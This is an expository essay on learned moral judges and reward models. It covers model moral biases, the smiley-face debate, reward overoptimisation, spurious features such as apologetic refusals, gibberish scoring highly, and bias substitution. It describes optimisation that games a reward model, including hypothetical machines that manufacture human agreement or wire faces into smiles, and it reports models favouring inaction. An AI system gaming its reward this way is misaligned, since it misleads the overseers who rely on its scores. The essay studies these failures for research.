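The size of these effects is hard to compare between people and models because the experiments usually measure different things. Researchers can give a model both versions of a case, with no memory of the first, and count how often its verdict changes (the flip rate). A person would remember, so researchers normally show each version to a different group and compare the groups' answers. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other approve of an act, perhaps only 10% of people would change their minds between versions, or perhaps 30% would change in one direction and 20% in the other. A 10-point difference between groups is therefore not comparable with a model's 10% flip rate, even if the cases are similar.

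In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same dilemmas to people and models. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have produced a better outcome. The researchers also reversed the question, so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models tended to answer "no" either way, so their decisions depended on the wording, but people showed no such tendency. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning suggested that these biases came from training the models as chatbots.

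This is good evidence that people were steadier than those models when the yes-or-no wording changed. It doesn't show that people are steadier in general, since they respond strongly to other wording changes, such as the one in the disease problem. Shaw and colleagues also didn't give their distracting texts to people, so their results don't show whether the story about the drunk would affect a human judge less than it affected GPT-4.1.

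Sauter and Schirmer put 20 of their dilemmas to 132 people, mostly young Europeans, and told them to follow their first intuition. In the original versions, people chose to break the rule 56.8% of the time. This rose by 8.3 points when the dilemma mentioned good consequences, by 10.5 when it described suffering, and by 12.2 when it involved someone close to them. The models' averages cover many dilemmas that people didn't see, so the sizes of the shifts aren't directly comparable.

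The table compares how much a variation shifted people's and models' judgements on each of the same 20 dilemmas. It gives rank correlations for three of the models, where 1 would mean that ranking the dilemmas by the size of the shift gives the same order for people and the model.

| Model | Good consequences | Suffering | Close relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
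| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so there is little evidence that these models respond to the same features as people. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of these correlations. OpenHermes, a small model, matched people's preferences in only 35% of those dilemmas, but its correlations were 0.52 for good consequences and 0.61 for suffering, higher than those of any model in the table.

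The recent GPT and Claude models were also more decisive than the group of people. In 60% of the dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. These models were as evenly split in at most 20%. But an even split among people doesn't show that each person was unsure, since half may have been certain that killing the gang's leader was right and the other half that it was wrong.

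## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned judge?

An occasional wrong verdict does limited harm if people ask a model only about the quarrels they happen to have. The harm can be much greater when another system searches for whatever the model scores highly, because the search also finds cases that the model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a learned judge scores answers correctly, except that one answer in every 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. Someone who takes the first answer gets one of these bad answers 0.1% of the time. Someone who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a bad answer about 63% of the time, and someone who generates 10,000 is almost certain to get one. In all three cases, the judge is 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen answers.

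### Smiling faces

People were arguing about this problem long before anyone could test it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned to reward far more intelligent ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

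Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

Two years later, Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right categories. Suppose the training data contains three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. A rule that accepts only smiling people fits these labels, and so does a rule that accepts anything shaped like a smile. A superintelligence would easily notice that a molecular smiley differs from a face, but the labels don't determine whether the difference matters. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky had already argued that a young, weak machine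 can't make molecular smileys, so nobody would correct it for making them until it was too powerful to correct.

Hibbard's best case, made in the same exchange, depends on a later version of his proposal. The machine would keep learning what happiness is and would be rewarded when its classifications agreed with people's. People disagree about borderline cases, but hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley is a human being. A sufficiently intelligent learner with this reward would pick up the consensus, much as people learn what others mean by a word.

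This is a good answer to the point about categories, provided people can go on correcting the machine. Yudkowsky replied that a machine rewarded by human agreement could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing. He also argued that, even without any misclassification, a machine that recognised exactly the expressions people call smiles could still get its reward by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded something similar, that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot.

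### Learning a score from comparisons

Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, but developers routinely train language models against learned judges. One such judge is a reward model, which scores outputs as people would. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to predict these choices.

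Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people choose $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

This is softmax with two categories. If the answers score 3 and 1, the model gives the first an 88% chance of being chosen. The loss is again the negative logarithm, which is 0.13 if people chose the first answer and 2.13 if they chose the second. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt.

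A reward model is in effect a normative classifier, because its labels record which answer people thought was better. One widely used dataset records which answer people judged more helpful and which less harmful, so a reward model trained on it has to combine rudeness, danger and usefulness into one score. A reward model can learn spurious features from its labels, as Delphi did, but its scores also shape how another model behaves.

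Developers can use the score in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Better, then worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true quality of answers changes as optimisation pressure increases. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, instead. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

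At first the gold score rose, and then it fell, which is called overoptimisation. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the improvement over the starting model followed a simple law:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily produce. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 0 with one answer, 1.9 with 100, and about 3.2 with 60,000, the largest number tested. The constant $a$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement.

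Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.1$. The gain in quality is then 0.9 at $d=1$ and 2.1 at $d=3$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$, then falls to 2.1 at $d=7$ and to zero at $d=10$. Reaching $d=5$ would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody using best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model this good would see the decline. If $b$ were 0.2, however, the peak would come at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with $b\log d$ in place of $bd$. Reinforcement learning also moved the answers much further for the same change in quality, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the two methods.

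Random error alone doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both with the same bell-shaped distribution. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average in quality. Selecting for higher scores therefore raises quality by only half as much as the score, but more selection still always raises it. As Gao and colleagues note, a decline requires either a different kind of noise or a different kind of error. Length could cause a decline if longer answers tend to be better among ordinary answers but become padded when a model pushes length to extremes.

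Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but had no clean law for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

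$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

More data therefore supports more optimisation, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, provided $K$ rises too. The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. These experiments also used a gold model in place of people, this time one with 70 billion weights. Neither study can detect an error that the gold model makes and the smaller models copy from it.

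### Apologies and list items

Features that a language model can exploit are often easy to find in the preference data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, such as a minimum length or number of list items, and write a short program to test for each one. They kept the patterns whose link to the labels also held in a second part of the data.

They applied this to RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences used to test reward models. Length and formatting predicted the labels in several parts of the collection. Among safety questions, the odds of one label were 161 times as high for answers with an apologetic refusal as for those without one. These labels may be sensible, since refusing a dangerous request is often right. But a reward model trained on similar data could learn to score answers by whether they apologise rather than by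 whether the request was dangerous.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model does this. That omission matters because, when they tested two classifiers on a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, neither relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10.

More direct evidence shows that reward models respond to the wrong things. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that they often reverse their ranking of two answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Deliberate search finds far worse errors, as it does with adversarial examples in images. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that meaningless text can score higher than good answers, even on a top-ranked reward model.

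### Squeezing the balloon

An obvious remedy for a reward model that favours long answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model in this way and compared it with versions trained without the penalty. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, or pieces of words) | 204 | 170 |
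| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because the pressure to score highly moved from length to another feature that the reward model favours. The length penalty probably discouraged expressions of doubt, since they take extra words. Some accuracy may have been lost simply because shorter answers can leave out useful reasoning. The rise in confidence is therefore better evidence of substitution than the loss of accuracy, though it comes from one small model.

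A penalty on length might also push a model giving moral advice towards telling people they were right. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the narrator were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, flattery didn't measurably increase in the training experiment.

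Substitution is hard to catch because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can establish whether a bias has been removed or has just moved to another feature, even if the check includes the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome depends on the answers the language model produces after optimisation, which aren't in the set. A developer has to carry out the optimisation, then measure both quality and other suspect features in the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported all of this.

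They also retested one published correction, which had reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. That correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, but selection compares answers to the same prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared after the correction, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones.

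### Corrections that don't name the feature

If penalising one feature leads the system to exploit another, it may be better to specify what the score should depend on. Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and compute the score from only one of them. A second scorer learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. This should leave only irrelevant features, such as length, in that part. The method made the reward model more accurate and its scores less sensitive to length and flattery. It also improved the language models trained with that reward model.

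In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from the answer and used its error as an extra signal when training the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier test collection, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, and best-of-$n$ sampling selected shorter answers.

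The decoder identified the original answer 87.7% of the time when the alternative was a wordier or more flattering rewrite. But it did no better than chance at distinguishing the answers people had chosen from those they had rejected, so it measures relevance to the question, not quality. It also penalises some good answers, since a refusal to help with something dangerous can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues had to switch the signal off when it conflicted too strongly with people's choices.

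*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the internal features that respond unusually strongly to reworded inputs. This greatly reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy. However, it finds these features by comparing ordinary inputs with altered ones, so it needs existing examples of the kind of alteration to guard against.

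### Knowing what people mean

Yudkowsky's essay calls it a fallacy to expect a simple word such as "good" to convey everything a machine needs to know. Critics now reply that simple words have turned out to work rather well. A current language model can explain that a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, though nobody trained it on labelled examples of molecular smileys. Although many rules fit its training data, the model learned one close to what people mean.

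Defenders of the essay are only half right when they answer that it was worried about what a machine would pursue, not what it could understand. The essay describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", and language models have learned those boundaries much better than it suggested they would. On this point the evidence favours Hibbard. But it does not affect the argument about permanent smiles, which assumes that the machine classifies smiles perfectly.

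Good understanding also doesn't guarantee a reliable score. A reward model usually starts as a language model and inherits much of its knowledge, yet optimisation still finds bad answers that score well. Asking a language model for an explicit verdict instead of a score might help, but verdicts also depend on how the case is presented. If each retelling of a quarrel had an independent 20% chance of flipping the verdict, someone who tried ten retellings would have an 89% chance of getting at least one flip. Flips would be less likely in a clear case and more likely in a close one.

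Optimists propose optimising only moderately, collecting people's judgements of the new answers, retraining the reward model and repeating. Gao and colleagues' law supports moderate optimisation, since quality improves before the peak. The other steps resemble Hibbard's revised proposal. But repeated correction didn't make the Go program KataGo safe from new attackers, even though it is always clear who won a game of Go. New judgements help a reward model only if people can recognise the bad answers, and a short, confident, wrong answer is easy to mistake for a good one.

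## Can moral relevance be learned from cases?

Critics of automated moral judgement can combine the failures of learned judges into a single argument, the argument from brittleness:

1. A learned judge relies on features that merely accompany correct verdicts in its training cases.
2. New moral cases separate those features from the ones that make a verdict correct.
3. No independent test reveals the resulting errors.
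4. So nobody should rely on a learned judge's verdict in a new moral case.

A few absurd verdicts don't establish this conclusion, because people also give absurd verdicts. The premises have to hold for learned moral classifiers in general and for most of the new cases they will be given.

### What a label leaves out

*Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (Graff, 2024) describes a hypothetical healthcare robot that looks after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. The robot learns from examples to intervene when he orders bread, but it may have learned to respond to anything shaped like bread rather than to gluten. If gluten-free bread later came on the market, a robot that had learned this would stop him from buying it and restrict his freedom for no good reason.

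Graff thinks such a robot lacks moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and in what way. He draws on Aristotelian philosophers who hold that no finite set of rules can capture this skill. People can pass it on because they share a biology and an upbringing. A parent correcting a child may ask "How would you feel if something like this happened to you?", while a network trained on labels learns only that the act was wrong. Many rules fit the same labels, so the premise that learned judges rely on features that accompany the morally relevant ones is plausible for classifiers trained only on labels.

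Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, is more hopeful. He argues that people become sensitive to ethically relevant features through the same general learning that teaches them about objects, language and other minds. By nine months, infants can work out people's goals from their behaviour. By three or four, children object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, although nobody has taught them to object to it. Railton suggests that machines could learn in a similar way, by predicting what people will do and working with them on shared tasks. The machines would need to represent people's goals and give them weight, but wouldn't need human feelings.

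His polls of students in his ethics lectures suggest what this learning might include. Each scenario in the polls involved a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless the student did something that would kill one.

| Scenario | What the student does | Would do it | Most common effect on trust in someone who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it hits one man | about 80% | No change |
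| Loop | Diverts it onto a loop, where one man's body stops it | about 80% | No change |
| Wave | Waves five people off the track, but one man steps onto it | 70–90% | No change |
| Footbridge | Pushes one man in front of the trolley | 25–30% | Less trust |
| Beckon | Lures one man in front of the trolley | about 35% | Less trust |

A classifier trained only on Switch and Footbridge could learn that pushing people is wrong and get both cases right. It would then get Beckon wrong, because nobody pushes anyone in that case. Railton thinks his students were partly asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, which would explain why their verdicts matched their answers about trust. He polled them informally and calls the results only suggestive. But if he is right, a learner with a good general model of people already has a relevant feature that a learner given only the verdicts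 would have to discover.

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, also start from Aristotle but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Graff. Aristotle thought people acquire virtue through practice and experience, so Berberich and Diepold consider machine learning a natural way to build a moral machine. They disagree with Graff about whether the experience has to be that of a creature like us.

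Language models provide some evidence on this, because they learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, which is closer to what Railton proposed than training on moral labels. Kilov and colleagues found that irrelevant additions barely changed the meaning of the considerations models listed. Yet a story about a drunk man shifted GPT-4.1's verdicts on unrelated acts. The models seem to have learned a good deal about what matters from general learning, but other details still affect their verdicts. This supports only a weaker version of the first premise, in which learned judges rely partly on accompanying features.

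### Reasons that change sides

The learning problem is harder if the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Moral particularists, most famously the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, think this happens all the time, and they deny that moral judgement depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls the underlying doctrine the holism of reasons. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it if the aim is to protest against a law that interferes in private life. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all.

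A formula shows how this differs from other views, although particularists may distrust the numbers. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a case has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let an act be acceptable if its total score is positive:

$$S(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,x_i$$

The weight $w_i(x)$ is how much feature $i$ counts for or against the act in case $x$. On the simplest view, each weight is the same in every case. On a more flexible view, the size of a weight can vary but its sign can't, so killing always counts against an act, but more heavily in some cases than in others. Under holism, the sign can change as well.

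With 20 features and fixed weights, a judge has to learn 20 numbers. If every weight can depend on all the other features, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations of features, and what the judge learns about one may not apply to the next. A feature that counts in favour of half the acts in the training data and against the other half may also look irrelevant, because on average it doesn't predict the label. Early in training, networks mostly learn features that agree with the label more often than they disagree, so they would tend to miss this one.

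Rare reversals cause a different problem. Suppose that keeping a promise is acceptable except when the other person no longer wants it kept, and that this exception occurs in one training case in 1,000. A judge that always approves of keeping promises is right in 99.9% of the training cases.

Particularists accept that moral learning is possible. Dancy's encyclopedia entry compares an experienced moral judge to a competent speaker who knows the many uses of the word "and". The word contributes something different in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", but speakers don't need a rule that covers every use. Similarly, earlier cases can show a judge how cruelty might matter in a new case, but they don't determine how it must matter there. Language models handle "and" very well, so networks can learn contributions that depend on context. But they learned this from vast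 amounts of text, where every prediction could be checked against the actual next word, and moral verdicts can't be checked in that way.

### Jack, Jill and the violinist

Dancy suggested in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that neural networks might show how people learn morality without principles. Guarini tested this with small networks. One from 2006 learned from the moral intuitions of 60 college students and, according to Graff, judged new examples with some accuracy.

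In 2013 Guarini described a later network that classified cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die. The cases drew on six motives and eight consequences. The network processed each case one phrase at a time and was trained to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

Some cases resembled a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thought you may do so, and argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network to judge that letting someone die to escape such an imposed burden is permissible, but killing someone to escape it is not. The network gave these verdicts in all 33 test cases of each kind.

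The network's internal representation didn't entirely match its verdicts. The network classified a case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but Guarini found that the case lay closer to the permissible cases in that representation, allowing for how widely each group was spread out. When he tested incomplete cases, the network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he instead replaced the verb with a blank and kept the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible.

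Guarini concludes that killing counted against an act throughout the network and escaping a burden counted in its favour, but that their relative weights changed between the middle of the network and its output. This network doesn't support the stronger kinds of holism because, in the formula's terms, the weights changed size but kept their signs. The change may explain how someone can find two cases similar and still judge them differently, as many people do with Thomson's cases.

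The experiment provides less evidence about whether a network can discover which features are relevant. Guarini had already reduced each case to an agent, an act, motives and consequences, which left out irrelevant details, such as a hospital token or an unpleasant smell, that the network might otherwise have used. He also chose the labels. If he had labelled the training cases so that killing counted in favour of some acts, the network might have learned that instead.

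### Testing without an answer key

A photographer can vary the lighting and angle of training images to cover most of the conditions in which an image classifier will be used. Graff doubts that anyone can do this for moral cases, because society keeps changing. Recreational drones, for instance, created situations that older examples didn't cover. He adds that a moral decision may depend on memories that two people share, which a programmer can hardly include in a training example.

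However, many new cases are combinations of familiar parts. A drone hovering outside a bedroom window raises much the same objection as a neighbour with binoculars, and a judge that has learned about both privacy and cameras may combine them correctly. CLIP did something similar when it recognised sketches of dogs after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. So only some new cases separate the relevant features from the ones that usually accompany them, and those cases can look ordinary.

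Describing the same quarrel to a model from each side, or changing an irrelevant detail, can expose some errors even if nobody knows who was at fault, so the premise that no independent test reveals the errors is too strong. But someone has to suspect the right detail first, and a model can pass all these tests and still depend on a detail that nobody thought to change.

Graff objects that a good record doesn't tell us how a judge will decide new cases. With people, we also go by the reasons they give, their tone of voice and whether they see the point when we correct them. He writes that we can only retrain a network on more examples and hope, because we can't ask it to imagine someone else's point of view. This is no longer true of language models. If a user asks one about gluten-free bread, it will explain that the point was to prevent harm from gluten.

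A judge that can give this explanation is less worrying than one that can't. But Zhao and colleagues showed with small models that good written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. A better test is to change the detail that the explanation names and see whether the verdict changes. Repeating this test over many cases can justify some trust in the judge on cases of that kind. This is more trust than the argument from brittleness allows, though users may want more.

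### A cube called a hippopotamus

A learned judge might pass every test and be right as often as an expert. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that equal accuracy still wouldn't justify equal trust. They imagine an oncologist who gets 950 out of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. If only the number of errors mattered, we should believe the AI, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the kind of error also matters.

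Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. A mistake like that would make us doubt everything he had told us about cubes. They define a strange error as one that results from a change to the input that people wouldn't notice or would consider irrelevant, and that would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. We can allow for an expert's mistakes because we make similar ones ourselves, but we can't anticipate strange errors in this way.

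Strange errors aren't automatically a reason to prefer the expert. In 1,000 cases the oncologist makes 50 mistakes and the AI makes 10, so the AI does less harm unless its average mistake is at least five times as harmful as the oncologist's. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recognise this trade-off. They consider a rule against using any model whose errors exceed a set level of strangeness, but object that it could exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones. A finite test also couldn't prove that a model would never exceed the limit.

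They also doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong, because a radical error seems to require many possible answers. This argument is weaker in ethics. Delphi chose from only a few labels, but its approval of genocide that creates jobs was at least as strange as Roger's hippopotamus.

Pairing the machine with a person, who would notice such a verdict at once, helps if someone re-examines their disagreements or if the person overrules only clearly absurd verdicts. Suppose both give yes-or-no verdicts with the accuracies above and make mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, both will be wrong about 0.5 times and they will disagree about 59 times, with the machine right in about 50 of those disagreements. If the person's verdict always prevails, the pair will make 50 mistakes, as many as the person alone. If 8 of the machine's 10 mistakes are absurd and the person overrules only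 those, 2 mistakes remain.

The reply therefore works well for errors that a person can recognise. But some strange errors look absurd only to someone who already knows the answer. In one of Rathkopf and Heinrichs' examples, an AI diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour, and a doctor who hasn't found the tumour may not find this odd. Pairing also does little about mistakes that people and machines share, such as those caused by the wording of a case. If the person sees the machine's verdict before forming an opinion, the two judgements are no longer independent.

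### A promise to a man and his copy

In some new cases, nobody knows the right answer. Suppose Ruth promised her friend Daniel never to publish his diaries. Before Daniel died, a company made a digital copy of him. The copy remembers the promise, talks as Daniel did, and tells Ruth that she may publish. Does the copy's permission release her from the promise?

*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) describes a system that judges moral scenarios by comparing them with stored ones. Suppose such a system has two stored scenarios and compares three features.

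| Who releases Ruth | Remembers the promise | Talks like Daniel | Has Daniel's body | Verdict on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, while alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| An impostor | No | Yes | No | Wrong |
| The digital copy | Yes | Yes | No | ? |

The copy shares two features with each precedent. If memory has slightly more weight than the body, publishing is acceptable, and if the body has more weight, it is wrong. The precedents can't determine the weights, because memory and body go together in both of them. A million more promises between ordinary people might not help. Even a case where Daniel had forgotten the promise but released her anyway would show only that memory isn't necessary. It wouldn't show whether memory is enough without the body. A trained network would still have some weights, perhaps because of its random starting point, and could give a confident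 verdict.

A judge could instead apply a principle. The website *Machine Ethics* describes deriving one from cases on which people agree, by identifying the relevant features and duties and then finding a principle that balances the duties when they conflict. For promises, this might produce "Keep your promise unless the person you made it to releases you." The judge must then decide whether the copy is that person.

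In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that every usual way of interpreting moral terms leads to trouble. If engineers fix a strict meaning, the machine will sometimes apply it in ways that people find inhuman. His example is a robot in the film *I, Robot* that saves a man from a car crash instead of a child because the child is slightly less likely to survive. If engineers allow flexible meanings, the machine may find a loophole that justifies something terrible. If it learns meanings from human behaviour, it may copy human failings and magnify them.

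In Ruth's case, a strict definition of "person" as a living human body rules out the release, and a flexible one allows either answer. Learning from how people use the word has the same problem as learning from the precedents, because people have so far used it for beings whose memories and bodies went together.

Arvan thinks people deal with such problems by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating over what their terms should mean. He expects that machines could eventually do this more reliably than we do. A reasoning model could take a first step by imagining two copies of Daniel, one that permits publication and one that forbids it. If any copy with Daniel's memories were Daniel, Ruth would be both released and not released. The model could find this contradiction without any labels, but deciding what to conclude from it takes another moral judgement.

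Graff quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that friends owe each other things partly because of a shared history that can't be repeated even in principle. If Nussbaum is right, Ruth's promise may bind her to the man she knew, in which case the copy can't release her. Neither judge considered this possibility. The copy's permission might still be excellent evidence of what Daniel would have wanted, as a letter from him would be. Someone might also reply that the copy shares the history too.

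People have no agreed answer either, so the case doesn't show that a human judge would be more accurate. It does show that explicit principles can make a problem easier to see. Anyone can see that the principle-based judge can't determine whether the word "person" applies, while the same problem can go unnoticed in the precedent-based judge's weights. But the principle came from familiar cases, so it may also leave out something important even if none of its words look doubtful.

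### Advice, screening or final decision

Ruth could reasonably ask a language model for advice. A list of considerations would help her more than a verdict, because she could check each one against what she knows about Daniel and reject any that didn't apply. Even if the model is a good judge, Ruth may have reason to make the final decision herself. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues that some decisions belong to human moral agents because of their relationships and responsibility, which an agent without consciousness can't share in the same way. A decision about a promise between friends is a plausible example.

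In screening, a machine goes through many cases and passes some to people. This is risky if the people can't overrule it. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud, often because of innocent administrative errors. Graff reports that journalists and members of parliament partly blamed the officials' dependence on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to assess individual cases.

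Screening also hides mistakes in the cases that the machine doesn't pass on. Having it pass on the cases it is unsure about won't reliably expose them, since it can be confident about an unusual case that looks ordinary. Suppose the machine clears 100,000 posts and is wrong about 100 of them. Reviewers who check a random 1,000 of those posts will find about one mistake, which gives them a rough idea of how rare the mistakes are but doesn't show them what the other 99 are like.

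Graff would let machines make final decisions in limited areas where people can list nearly all the relevant features and state exactly how each one counts. One candidate is deciding which patients to treat first in a disaster. Most countries already use formal procedures for this because they want the choice to be impersonal. Even there, he prefers explicit rules, or a mixture of rules and learning, to a system that has only learned from examples. He also accepts that other benefits can outweigh some moral errors, as they might if self-driving cars saved many lives.

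Someone will still suffer from errors nobody could have predicted. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think developers and hospitals remain culpable if they test carelessly or hide from patients the risk of strange errors. For the remaining cases, they recommend compensation that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame.
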